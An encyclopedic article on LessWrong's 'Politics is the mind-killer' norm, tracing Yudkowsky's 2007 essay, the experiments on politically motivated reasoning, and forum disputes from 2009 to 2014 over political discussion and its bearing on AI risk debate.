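# "Politics is the mind-killer": LessWrong's norm against political argument and its effect on AI risk discussion

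## The 2007 post and what it asked of readers

"Politics is the mind-killer" is a slogan on LessWrong, an internet forum about human rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and writes about AI, adapted it from a line about fear in the novel *Dune* and used it as the title of a short essay on 18 February 2007. He advised people who write about reasoning to keep contemporary politics out of their examples. Users later turned this advice into a custom of discouraging political argument, and the moderators added a version of it to the front-page rules. Many of the people who first worried about AI risk debated it on LessWrong, so critics have asked whether the custom also kept them from thinking about governments, institutions and power.

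Yudkowsky published the essay in 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. Two months earlier, the economics site Econlib (2006) had recommended Overcoming Bias as the best group academic blog around. LessWrong opened in 2009 and took over Yudkowsky's essays, and a new team rebuilt the site in 2017. Scott Alexander, a blogger from the same circle, recalls in *The Craft And The Codex* that the community began with the idea of rationality as a martial art, a set of skills that people could train. Given that background, the essay makes most sense as a teacher's advice on which exercises to set for beginners.

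People discussed AI from early on. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument, begun on Overcoming Bias, about how abruptly an AI might surpass its makers. LessWrong later gained a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, now usually called alignment. Posts there also appear on LessWrong. Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score, karma, affects how many other people see them. A writer can therefore be discouraged by a falling karma score, as well as by a moderator or a hostile reply.

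One listing shows "Politics is the Mind-Killer" with 308 points and 243 comments. Nearly all of those points must have come from people who read the essay after it moved to LessWrong. Several hundred later posts and comments link to it, some as recent as May 2026.

### The claims in the essay

Yudkowsky opens *Politics is the Mind-Killer* with an evolutionary argument. Among early humans, he says, politics determined who had food, mates and allies, and being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. People still have the reflexes that evolved under those conditions, though the stakes are gone. His example is the minimum wage, where someone who argues about it today is "executing adaptations for an ancestral environment". He offers no citation and treats the reasons as obvious. When LessWrong users reread the essay together in April 2011, in *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*,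 one of them asked whether this part had any citations. The essay's practical advice rests on the claim that people reason worse about politics than about other things, which psychologists have since tried to test. The advice would still hold if the evolutionary account turned out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky describes the mechanism with the phrase "Arguments are soldiers." Once people know which side they are on, they support every argument that helps it and attack every argument that hurts it, whether or not the argument is true, because conceding a point feels like betraying their own troops. He adds that this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence evenly at work, so on his account professional training offers little protection.

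Some readers worried about how others might use this idea. One commenter under the essay observed that "people go funny in the head" easily becomes a counterargument to anything, since it applies to true political claims as well as false ones. Another complained that labeling all political discussion mind-killed helps people who benefit from the status quo. Neither objection refutes the psychological claim, but both identify a drawback that the essay leaves out. The second would matter a good deal to anyone trying to show that an institution works badly.

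Yudkowsky also criticizes a standard AI exercise about Richard Nixon. The exercise illustrates nonmonotonic reasoning, the everyday kind in which a new premise can cancel a conclusion, as it never can in ordinary deductive logic. A bird presumably flies, for example, until one learns that it is a penguin. In the exercise, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Is he a pacifist? The two rules of thumb conflict, and a program has to rank them or withhold an answer. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would pick an example that stirs up readers' loyalties, distracts them from the logic, and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suspects that the inventor just enjoyed taking a dig at Republicans.

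The 2011 readers disagreed about whether the Nixon example was a dig at all. One pointed out that most people are not pacifists and nobody thinks the worse of them for it. Another replied that an abrupt political example in a technical text signals to dissenters that the community expects agreement, so they must either keep quiet or protest and look ridiculous. A third recalled that Nixon's opponents had used the contrast between his Quaker background and his aggressive politics as evidence of dishonesty, and thought the example distracting whether or not it was insulting. That last point is enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, because a lecturer can teach the same logic with the penguin example.

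When a writer's subject is politics itself, Yudkowsky recommends using an example from distant history, like Louis XVI and the French Revolution. This lets the writer discuss politics without involving current factions. It works well for general points, such as how rulers lose the loyalty of their officials, but less well for someone who wants to know if a present-day agency could inspect an AI laboratory, because no eighteenth-century case contains the answer.

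Yudkowsky also says he does not think "we should be apolitical". He calls politics an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality, but a terrible one for learning or discussing rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational". This distinction is subtle and easy to lose on a forum where almost every conversation is in some sense about rationality.

Yudkowsky's closing example goes further than the advice about Nixon. He says a writer whose topic is attempts to ban evolution from school curricula should go ahead and discuss them, but should not blame the whole Republican Party, because some readers may be Republicans who see a few rogues at fault. He adds that it does not matter whether the party really is to blame; the community is better off without the accusation. He is asking writers to leave out a claim that might be true and relevant. This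 is a real sacrifice for a group that prizes accurate belief, and he accepts it knowingly for the sake of the conversation.

Summaries of the essay tended to omit these qualifications. The LessWrong wiki's version, which the 2011 readers saw, begins its advice with "If you must talk about politics" and leaves out the sentence about not being apolitical. *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, a wiki page by Dixon-Luinenburg, Yudkowsky and the user bogus, also appears on the Alignment Forum. It quotes the passages on evolution and on soldiers, then describes the essay and its companions as a series on how "politics damages our sanity". Someone who knew only the title and the wiki could reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky wanted people to stop discussing politics.

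### Yudkowsky on regulation, March 2007

Within four weeks of the essay, Yudkowsky published several posts that dealt with government policy, which suggests he did not want political discussion gone. One, on 3 March, took up Hanson's idea of shops allowed to sell otherwise banned products. Yudkowsky argued that some buyers would die, that they would not deserve it, and that a supporter of the shops should say so openly and defend the policy by weighing its benefits against its harms. He held that when a policy has many effects, they will almost never all favor one side.

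A few days later, Yudkowsky published a post based on a remark about badly designed cars by a man named Burch. According to PeerInfinity's wiki entry *Burch's Law*, the remark was that if people have a right to be stupid, the market will supply "as much stupidity as can be sold". The entry extends the remark to lotteries and cigarettes. Some readers thought Yudkowsky was arguing for regulation.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Blue or Green on Regulation?*, answered them on 15 March. Blue and Green are his stand-ins for political camps, named after the chariot-racing factions of the ancient world; according to LessWrong's page on *Blues & Greens (metaphor)*, he had been using them since December 2006. According to the summaries in *[SEQ RERUN] Blue or Green on Regulation?*, he supposes that much of what the Greens say against free markets is true, and that innocent people are crushed by powers beyond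 their understanding. He also supposes that most of what the Blues say against regulators is true, and that regulators are fallible people with poor incentives who take a sledgehammer to a delicate balance. In that case, Burch's remark is a fact about markets and commits nobody to a camp, and the sensible course is to estimate the right amount of regulation case by case.

This is abstract, but it is about politics. The claim that regulators have poor incentives belongs to political economy, the study of how power, incentives and institutions shape economic and political outcomes. One reader of the rerun said his first thought during the exercise was that regulation always makes things worse. He then noticed that this was not why he opposed it. He thought the use of force was immoral, and had been looking for a prediction to support that moral view.

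Yudkowsky had argued about AI policy earlier still. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), an email to a mailing list, quotes his challenge to supporters of AI regulation to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said none of them had ever done so. Bill Hibbard answered that his case for regulation rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without it, and that he did not claim to know all the details. This was an ordinary policy dispute that did not involve political parties. A much later LessWrong post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, takes a similar approach, listing possible harms from AI rules and appealing to the principle that policy debates should not appear one-sided.

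### Three readings, and the minimum wage

Readers can take at least three different instructions from all this. Yudkowsky's own example, the minimum wage, shows how far apart they are.

On the narrowest reading, he asks writers not to teach rationality with current political examples. Someone explaining confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only the evidence that suits one's view, should use an example like horoscopes instead of people who ignore studies of the minimum wage. The same writer may still publish a review of how the minimum wage affects employment, and may even end it by endorsing a party's bill, because the minimum wage is then the topic rather than an illustration of something else.

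On a wider reading, people should avoid partisan argument, meaning argument for or against a current party, politician or camp. They could still publish the review of the employment evidence, or a post on why legislatures fix a wage in dollars and then let inflation erode it. They could not publish a post that accuses one party of despising the poor or the other of wanting to ruin small firms. Writers can't control, though, whether readers see partisanship in a post that avoids it. If the review concludes from the evidence alone that the wage should rise, some readers will assume the writer supports the camp that already thinks so, much as some took Burch's remark as advocacy for regulation.

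The widest reading is that people should avoid politics as a subject. Under this reading, the review is unwelcome however careful it is, and so is the post about legislatures. A writer could at most risk a historical example, such as the wage ceilings that English kings imposed after the Black Death, which would tell readers little about fast-food workers.

The essay's advice on examples supports the first reading, and its advice on the Republican Party supports the second. The essay contradicts the third. But the norm depends on what readers did, and they may have followed the title rather than the text. In November 2010 someone linked to the essay in a LessWrong thread about how minimum wage laws harm people, a policy question with no mention of a party.

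LessWrong users also distinguish between the object level, arguing about a particular issue, and the meta level, arguing about the general pattern it belongs to. Whether Congress should raise the minimum wage is an object-level question, while why debates over wages go so badly is a meta-level one. A forum could come to welcome meta-level discussion of politics and shun object-level discussion without anyone having decided on it. Its members would then know little about politics despite knowing a lot about political bias.

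### What each answer predicts

The difference matters in practice for AI risk. Some researchers fear that people will lose control gradually, through competition and institutional change, without any single AI suddenly seizing power. To judge that danger, they need some understanding of state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) and institutional decay (an institution's gradual loss of the ability or will to serve its purpose). Did LessWrong's norm keep these topics out of the discussion?

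If the norm excluded politics altogether, even non-partisan analysis should be scarce, such as posts on how agencies fail or how laboratories capture their regulators. Dry, careful posts of this kind should have drawn low karma, moderators' warnings or replies linking to the 2007 essay. If the norm barred only partisan argument, abstract analysis should be common and well received, and those negative responses should begin when a writer names a living politician or takes a political side.

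The norm may also have worked indirectly, if people who like political argument went elsewhere and those who stayed got little practice at it and little credit for trying. If so, LessWrong would still contain political analysis, but its members would have little skill at it or interest in it. Posts would ignore what political scientists already know, attract few replies, and lead to no further work. The community would also have acted clumsily when events forced it into actual politics.

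A shortage of posts about institutions would not by itself show that the norm discouraged them, because there are other possible explanations. Yudkowsky told a reader in March 2007 that he had started out as a libertarian and grown less political because his opinions would make no difference to policy and he had other work to do. He had doubted the case for AI regulation nearly four years before he wrote the essay. Programmers and mathematicians may prefer technical problems, and anyone who expects one AI to take over within days has little reason to study government institutions. A critic who blames the norm has to identify someone who had something to say about institutions and was discouraged from saying it, and show who discouraged them. The norm's indirect effect is the hardest to check this way, because a person who lost interest and never wrote a post left nothing in the archive.

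## Experiments on whether politics impairs reasoning

Psychologists can test Yudkowsky's claim by giving people the same problem in political and in neutral terms and comparing their answers. The best-known attempt is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In spring 2013, six years after Yudkowsky's essay, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and three colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Others read that it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were identical in both versions.

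### The table and the right answer

A statistics class exercise, *Conditional probability experiment*, reproduces the table. In one of the skin-cream versions it looks like this:

| | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 |

The question is whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than those who did not. Most people start from the largest number, the 223 cream users who got worse, and compare it with a neighboring number, either the 75 cream users who got better or the 107 people who got worse without the cream. Both comparisons make the cream look harmful, and both are mistakes. The first leaves out everyone who went without the cream, and the second overlooks that more than twice as many people used it as did not.

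The right method is to compare proportions. Among cream users, 223 out of 298 (74.8 percent) got worse, compared with 107 out of 128 (83.6 percent) among the others. Cream users were therefore more likely to get better (25.2 percent against 16.4 percent), which is evidence that the cream helps.

Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. In a second version, they swapped the column headings so that the same numbers counted against the cream. They made two more versions about handgun bans, with rows for cities with and without a ban and columns for cities where crime rose or fell. Each participant saw only one of the four versions. A supporter of gun control who glances at the table and sees crime apparently rising under a ban has a reason to check the arithmetic, while an opponent has no such reason and may stop at the shortcut.

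### Results by party and numeracy

The participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Kahan and colleagues placed them on a single scale that combined party and ideology. Overall, 59 percent of participants misread the table. Among those in the top tenth for numeracy, 75 percent read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57 percent did so with the handgun table. That drop is the study's most direct support for the idea that people think worse about politics.

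The errors also followed party lines. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues compared people who got three numeracy questions right with people who got seven right. The low scorers were 25 percentage points more likely to read the handgun table correctly when the right answer suited their side than when it didn't. For the high scorers, the difference was 45 points.

Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When the table showed crime rising under a ban, conservative Republicans who scored high in numeracy were 21 percentage points more likely to be right than those who scored low. When it showed crime falling, the gap was only 3 points. For liberal Democrats, the gap was 32 points when crime fell and 11 when it rose, and the 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. When the table was about skin cream, party made no difference at any level of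 numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One citizen's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but a citizen whose opinion differs from their group's can lose friends and even work. It therefore makes sense for individuals to use whatever skill they have to keep agreeing with their group, even though the public as a whole ends up misinformed. This resembles Yudkowsky's account of arguments as soldiers, except that it relies on present-day penalties for disloyalty rather than on conditions in the Stone Age.

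The result combines two claims. The first, partisan bias, is that people read evidence less accurately when it goes against their political side. The 2007 essay's argument depends only on this claim. The second, motivated numeracy, is that people who are good with numbers are more biased than others. If true, it would give a forum full of programmers an especially good reason to avoid politics, because their skill with numbers would make their bias worse. But the evidence for it is weaker. The difference between the 25-point gap and the 45-point gap is 20 points, give or take 16, so it could be as small as 4.

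### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The cognitive scientists Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce motivated numeracy. Their study was testing a way to reduce bias, and a guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed that it counted as a replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) then tested for the effect in 746 Western Europeans, using immigration policy as the topic. They say that they reproduced it, but that partisan bias was no greater among highly numerate people than among others.

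Later teams mostly preregistered their studies, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose one afterwards to get the result they wanted. The largest of these studies, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for political differences to widen with numeracy.

Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no partisan bias. In October 2020 they gave 1,500 Americans one table about a skin cream and one about a COVID-19 subject such as masks, lockdowns, vaccines or the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all the tables. One possible reason is that party positions had not yet settled, and participants who were unsure which answer suited their party could hardly have favored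 it. Maguire and colleagues had expected Democrats to be the ones to suspect a vaccine of side effects, because Kamala Harris had expressed doubts about any vaccine put out by the Trump administration.

Kahan and Peters responded to the failed replications by arguing that small samples of easily recruited people do not represent typical Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to address this objection. They used a panel that recruits its members by random sampling, and one of the original authors agreed that it was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants read one table, with Kahan's numbers, about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

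Stagnaro and colleagues found partisan bias, with participants 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. But more numerate participants were no more biased than others. A given rise in numeracy was associated with a gain of about 11 points in accuracy whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the less numerate half was more biased (19 points) than the more numerate half (2 points), although the trend was not statistically significant. In earlier work, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one successful independent replication, from Australia, six failures and three mixed results.

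The most recent of these replications is weaker evidence. For *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) tested 1,000 American adults from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and registered their plan only after analyzing the first 429. They found no motivated numeracy by political identity, but participants did no better than guessing, answering correctly half the time, so the null result means less than it would in a more attentive sample. Accuracy was about the same for handguns as for skin cream. Drawing the figures as bars on a pair of number lines raised accuracy from 43 to 56 percent, and helped no more with handguns than with skin cream. Many of the mistakes in these experiments evidently come from the difficulty of comparing fractions.

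Motivated numeracy has held up badly, while partisan bias has held up better, though the effect is modest. Both parties seem prone to it. Guay and Johnston's 2022 study found little evidence that conservatives were more biased than liberals, according to a recheck by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues.

### Prior beliefs

Even the partisan bias may not come from political motivation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, pointed out that Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about the facts as well as different loyalties. Two people with opposite beliefs who rely on them to interpret a confusing table will give different answers, even if neither wants to protect anything. If numerate people rely more on their existing beliefs, that would produce Kahan's whole pattern.

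Suppose a woman thinks it 80 percent likely that handgun bans reduce crime, and assumes that a properly conducted study will usually show the truth. She looks at a table like this one, and her first impression is that crime rose under the ban, but she knows that her first impressions of such tables are right only 60 percent of the time. Before she looked, her odds that the table showed a fall were 4 to 1. Her impression should cut them by a third, to 8 to 3, so she should still think a fall 73 percent likely and answer that crime fell. A man who began at 20 percent and reasoned the same way from the same first impression should end at 14 percent and answer that crime rose. The two would split along party lines even though both followed the same sensible procedure. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, by the same three authors, argues more broadly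 that the standard study designs often cannot show what causes the bias.

Some results fit this explanation well. In the study by Kahan and colleagues, people of average politics were 26 points more likely to get the handgun table right when it showed crime rising, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail, which is a prior belief and has little to do with party. Maguire and colleagues asked a nonpolitical question, whether a dry cough is more common with COVID-19 than with flu, and about 86 percent of participants said it was, whichever answer the table supported. Yu and Opfer found that numeracy helped people more when a table agreed with what they already thought, for skin cream as well as guns, though they had not planned that analysis.

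Kahan, whom Maguire and colleagues quote, answers that loyalty may shape both people's prior beliefs and how they read new evidence, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. Stagnaro and colleagues, two of whom had raised the objection, measured participants' prior beliefs and adjusted for them, which reduced the partisan bias only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is the best evidence that loyalty has an effect of its own, but it isn't conclusive, because a short survey question measures a belief crudely and beliefs it missed could explain some of the remaining bias.

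The difference matters for the norm because politics is a special hazard, as Yudkowsky said, only if loyalty causes the errors. If prior beliefs cause them, people will make the same errors on any subject where they already have strong opinions, as many people do about politics.

### LessWrong's own test, July 2012

LessWrong users tried a small test of their own in July 2012, about nine months before Kahan's team collected its data, in a post titled "Is Politics the Mindkiller? An Inconclusive Test." The test was indeed inconclusive, and a discussion thread could not have settled the question however it went. Participants choose to join and know what is being tested, and most regular readers of the site would have known the slogan already. Politeness may reflect good manners rather than good reasoning, and if participants quarrel, nobody can tell whether they would have quarreled as much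 about a nonpolitical topic such as skin cream.

### Partisan examples and institutional subjects

The experiments support the advice to avoid political examples when teaching. If a teacher illustrates a point about statistics with gun control, students who dislike the answer are likely to make somewhat more mistakes. The teacher can make the same point just as well with the skin-cream table. The bias is also about as strong in numerate people as in others, so clever readers on a forum have no reason to think they are immune.

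These experiments give much less support to avoiding institutions and power as subjects. Stagnaro and colleagues chose their five topics because both parties had felt strongly about them in earlier testing. None of the experiments used a question about government on which the parties had no position, such as whether factory inspectors find more violations when they arrive unannounced. Kahan's theory predicts no special trouble with such questions. He and his colleagues write that "the conditions that trigger this sort of response are rare", and their examples of facts that do not divide Americans include some about what governments do and how well they do it, such as the benefits of public police and fire services and of a currency that the government guarantees.

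A subject can become polarized over time. Police accountability was one of the five polarized topics, and a careful writer on police oversight might now meet the same bias as a writer on guns. The risk depends on whether a question has become a sign of party membership, which a writer can check case by case. The experiments also tested people answering alone in a few minutes, so they cannot show whether a long written discussion corrects such errors or adds to them. Kahan and colleagues want researchers to find ways to keep factual questions from becoming tests of loyalty, so that ordinary people can go on discussing them. They do not recommend avoiding contested questions or leaving them to experts whom the public cannot influence.

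## How the advice became a custom on LessWrong, 2009 to 2014

Most regular users of LessWrong were already avoiding politics when Kahan's team ran its experiment in 2013, and no moderator had told them to. Yudkowsky had written his essay as advice and had not made it official policy even on Overcoming Bias. One longtime LessWrong user said the norm was mostly preemptive, because even before the site existed, people had believed that politics was the mind-killer, and they didn't want to discuss it there.

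Users enforced the custom by downvoting political comments or replying to them with the slogan. LessWrong's software hid comments with low scores and made users with very negative karma wait several minutes between comments.

### Offensive comments about gender, 2009

In July 2009, when LessWrong was a few months old, *Sayeth the Girl* (Alicorn, 2009) asked other users to stop posting comments that casually objectified women, meaning comments that discussed a woman as an object rather than as someone who makes her own choices. Users disagreed about whether such comments explained why so few women took part. One doubted it, because much busier sites had openly sexist trolls and still attracted a larger share of women.

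Another user suspected that most of the complaints came from people speaking for hypothetical women. A woman who was a longtime reader of Overcoming Bias replied that she was real and that the comments put her off, even when she didn't feel personally insulted. She compared them to tangled syntax, which a reader can usually decipher but the writer could easily have fixed.

The proposed sanction was the downvote. Some users pointed out that administrators did not need to censor anything, since anyone could already downvote whatever they disliked. An opponent replied that downvoting what one dislikes was different from officially encouraging people to downvote a whole class of comments because one woman objected to them. In *Being saner about gender and rationality*, another thread from 2009, one user argued that people should downvote posts that encourage harmful attitudes. The same user reported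 that somebody had downvoted roughly 80 of their comments on unrelated subjects, and suspected an opponent from the gender debate.

In *The Nature of Offense*, the computer engineer Wei Dai collected users' explanations of why the comments had caused offense. Alicorn thought they treated a person as a non-person. Another user thought the offense came from the writer analyzing a group that included the reader but not himself. Wei Dai thought that people take offense at threats to their status. He ended by asking readers to take offense less readily when an important idea can't be separated from questions of status. He later said that users had become more careful about both giving and taking offense, and in 2019 he cited the episode in an argument about political discussion.

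A user called cousin_it thought Wei Dai's post was the one useful result of the site's charged discussions. He said physicists don't work on antigravity because they have no promising way to attack it. He thought LessWrong had no way to attack politics or gender relations either, and would rather people talked about math until someone had a real insight. This argument differs from Yudkowsky's, and it applies to dry institutional questions as much as to partisan ones.

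An opponent answered that knowledge of social questions is so poor that smart, unbiased amateurs could easily improve on it. He added that people who refuse to think about politics become pawns of forces they don't understand. Another user expected such amateurs to produce plausible but wrong contrarian ideas, which other amateurs would struggle to refute.

By 2011 some users were treating politics with contempt as well as caution. In the thread *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*, one user explained that "bunk" meant refusing to see the world through a standard ideology. A critic replied that lawyers also take sides and present only the evidence that suits them. If that was the problem, the critic argued, LessWrong should also adopt "law is the mind-killer" and stop discussing the murder case against Amanda Knox. Users were evidently willing to argue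 about a prosecution, even though courts are as much a part of government as legislatures are.

### A proposal to relax the custom, January 2012

In January 2012 thomblake, who had been enforcing the custom, said in *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* that it had gone too far. He had reread Yudkowsky's essay after a series of posts by someone he called a well-meaning troll. He concluded that users had turned its advice about examples into a ban on politics, though he allowed that perhaps only a few people, himself included, had done so. He wanted users to stop downvoting posts merely for being political when the subject related directly to rationality. He still wanted to keep politics out of the comments on most posts and to send passing activists to a special thread.

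Raemon, who later helped run the site, replied that the taboo was one of the best things about LessWrong. He said that anyone who thinks they can make a rational point about politics without starting a sprawling, harmful argument is probably wrong. He cited the site's threads on seasteading, the idea of founding new communities at sea, as examples.

Another user agreed with thomblake about the essay and with Raemon about the custom, and described the custom as a scale of increasing penalties rather than a fixed rule. People could mention politics if they showed that they knew what they were doing. High-status users got more leeway, the user said, except those with the very highest status, because a community often holds such people strictly to its norms as a symbol. The community could also discuss politics if it really needed to. The user's first example was a bill in Congress to regulate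 research on "friendly AI," the usual term then for AI that would be safe and good for humanity.

On this account, LessWrong would have allowed discussion of AI policy once a bill existed. Before then, its members would have had little reason to study how Congress or its agencies work, so they might have been badly prepared when the bill arrived.

A user who wanted a thread on political theory thought the custom was already much too broad. He didn't want to discuss the Republican primary between Newt Gingrich and Mitt Romney, but he said a vocal portion of LessWrong also treated democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries as off limits, which made some real-world problems very hard to discuss. This is direct testimony that some users took the essay in its widest sense, as advice to avoid politics as a subject. But it is one person's impression, and he didn't cite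 a particular post on juries or democracy that users had voted down.

The thread has a small example of how that reading spread. Although thomblake had quoted the passage in which Yudkowsky denies that Overcoming Bias should be apolitical, a commenter further down gave the essay's intended lesson as "Don't talk about Politics on LessWrong."

Another commenter attacked the custom itself, arguing that people call an argument "mind-killed" when they can't answer it, and that low karma then discredits everything else its author writes. He had a point about karma, since a user's score carries over from one subject to the next. But his comment was very long and insulted his opponents, calling them dim-witted and worse, and someone replied that he wouldn't persuade an audience by insulting it.

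### Politics threads and the meaning of "politics"

thomblake's special thread appealed to people on both sides. One skeptic liked the idea because it might keep political comments out of everything else, and because the result would show whether people like him were right. The would-be host of the political theory thread drafted ground rules. He asked participants to read each other charitably, to distrust the impulse to vote when they felt strongly, and to leave the quarrel behind when they left the thread.

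Others doubted that anyone could follow the last rule. They expected users to label each other Blue or Green and to vote accordingly on every subject afterward. Some suggested using separate pseudonyms for political discussion, or not allowing votes in it. Others worried that newcomers would see the threads, decide that LessWrong belonged to the other side, and leave, so that over the years the site would actually come to lean one way.

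Users later held some threads dedicated to politics, but these couldn't settle the disagreement. The main harm skeptics predicted was biased voting on other subjects. Votes were anonymous, so nobody could tell whether someone had downvoted a post about probability because they disagreed with its author about taxes.

Part of the trouble was that users meant different things by "politics." In September 2012 a user posted *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, about a newspaper column in which Gene Healy had used Yudkowsky's slogan to argue that politics makes people worse. Some commenters consulted a dictionary, and one doubted that Yudkowsky had ever meant the art or science of government. Another said he had always taken the word to mean tribal loyalty to powerful governmental or nationalist camps. He said it could not mean political principles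 or opinions, because LessWrong users discussed those all the time, usually civilly and sometimes usefully.

This contradicts the complaint about juries and democracy from eight months earlier. Both users were describing the site from memory, and both may have been partly right if careful political comments survived in some threads and drew hostile replies in others. A third user thought even "partisan" was too narrow, because discussions of feminism and of "creepy" behavior had broken down quickly and bitterly though they had nothing to do with presidential elections. He blamed personal identity, an idea he took from the programmer and essayist Paul Graham.

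Users also argued about which way LessWrong leaned. Some thought that unusual ideologies were treated leniently because they had no chance of winning an election and so didn't seem political. The usual examples were anarchists, libertarians and neoreactionaries, a group of online writers who reject democracy and social equality. Others disagreed, pointing out that neoreactionaries met fierce opposition as soon as they brought up race. One user later recalled that the neoreactionaries were exciting for a few months, but then began to dominate unrelated conversations and sway votes out of proportion to their numbers.

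The comments on LessWrong may not have reflected the views of its members. In *[LINK] Why I'm not on the Rationalist Masterlist*, a user looked at figures on members' attitudes to feminism and concluded that most people who posted were conventionally liberal on social issues but stayed out of arguments about them. He suggested that they didn't feel strongly, that they preferred to discuss logic and futurism, or that they wrongly believed their views were unpopular and that they would lose karma for expressing them. If the last explanation is right, these users were following the custom to avoid a penalty they might not have received.

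### The objection from coherent extrapolated volition, 2013

In 2013 a user argued that LessWrong's ideas about AI were themselves political. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The user couldn't see how anyone would build this without some system for voting on and weighting human values. Its designers would have to measure the values of at least a representative sample of humanity and decide what to do when those values conflict. The user considered this a political problem, and also an economic one once people's values compete for resources. He added that invoking a friendly superintelligence doesn't explain what algorithm it runs.

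Suppose six people in ten mildly prefer to keep a forest, and the other four desperately want the land for food. An AI that only counts how many people want each outcome will keep the forest, but one that also weighs how much each person cares may clear it. Yudkowsky hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would largely agree, which would make such conflicts rarer. The designers would still have to choose a method for resolving the rest and decide whose values to count.

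In one reply, a user accepted that this was politics in the broad sense of concern for society's future, but still defended the custom. He said that conventional politics is mostly a negotiation over power between tribes, and that people can discuss a subject more sanely before the tribes notice it. He also expected AI to develop faster than politicians could respond, and thought that what legislatures and parties said about it would matter about as much as the record industry's lawsuit against the file-sharing service Napster. This gave him a reason to neglect government that had nothing to do with the risk of bad argument.

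Another user said he tried to discuss the policy question without partisan language. He might ask, for example, whether a Blue politician would oppose friendly AI for fear of losing status, and he would mention real parties only when the conversation needed them. He admitted that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was a harder case. CEV raises the question of whose values count, and removing the party names from that question does not resolve the conflict of interests.

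The critic in this exchange had criticized both the slogan and a central LessWrong idea. People answered him on the merits, and nobody told him to drop the subject. But he introduced the comment as part of his own effort to "shut up," so he was at least aware that he was near the limit of acceptable discussion.

### The mass-downvoting case, 2014

The most serious sanction of these years was for using votes against other users. In June 2014 Kaj Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, published a message from a developer at Trike, the company that maintained the site's software. One user had downvoted more than half of another's comments, hundreds in all, while the victim's next-largest downvoter had taken only 15 points from him. The site let people cast four downvotes for every point of karma they had, so someone with 120 points could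 cast 480.

The developer suggested several responses, from asking for an explanation to imposing a ban, and left the decision to the moderators. Sotala had received his moderator powers to fight spam and didn't feel he had the authority to decide alone, so he asked the users for guidance. Some wanted a warning or a ban, and one of the targets wanted LessWrong to publish regular statistics on mass downvoting. Another user wanted to abolish downvotes, citing a study of 42 million comments on four news sites in which people whose comments were downvoted wrote worse ones afterward.

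On 3 July Sotala permanently banned the user Eugine_Nier. He had found that the same account was by far the largest downvoter of six other people who had complained, and that it had targeted an eighth. He relied on a rule against harassing individuals, which mentioned insulting comments, and held that it covered votes as well. At first the ban stopped Eugine_Nier only from posting. It stopped him from voting three weeks later, after the developers made the necessary change to the software.

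According to Sotala, Eugine_Nier admitted the downvoting and said he was "weeding" out users who weren't rational enough, because karma was failing to keep out weak material. Sotala did not give politics as the motive in either post, but some of the targets did. One said that mass downvoting had begun right after debates about gay rights, feminism or racism. Another agreed, but warned against linking the behavior to one ideology, since someone on the opposite side could easily have done the same.

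Both accounts could be true, because a man who takes his opponents' politics as proof of bad reasoning could sincerely call his votes a defense of rationality. The evidence for a political motive is only moderate, because it depends on the memories of people he had harmed, and the report Sotala received showed vote totals without dates. Sotala also found that someone else had a balance of 1,625 downvotes against a single user. That user had asked him not to ban mass downvoters, so Sotala issued a warning instead.

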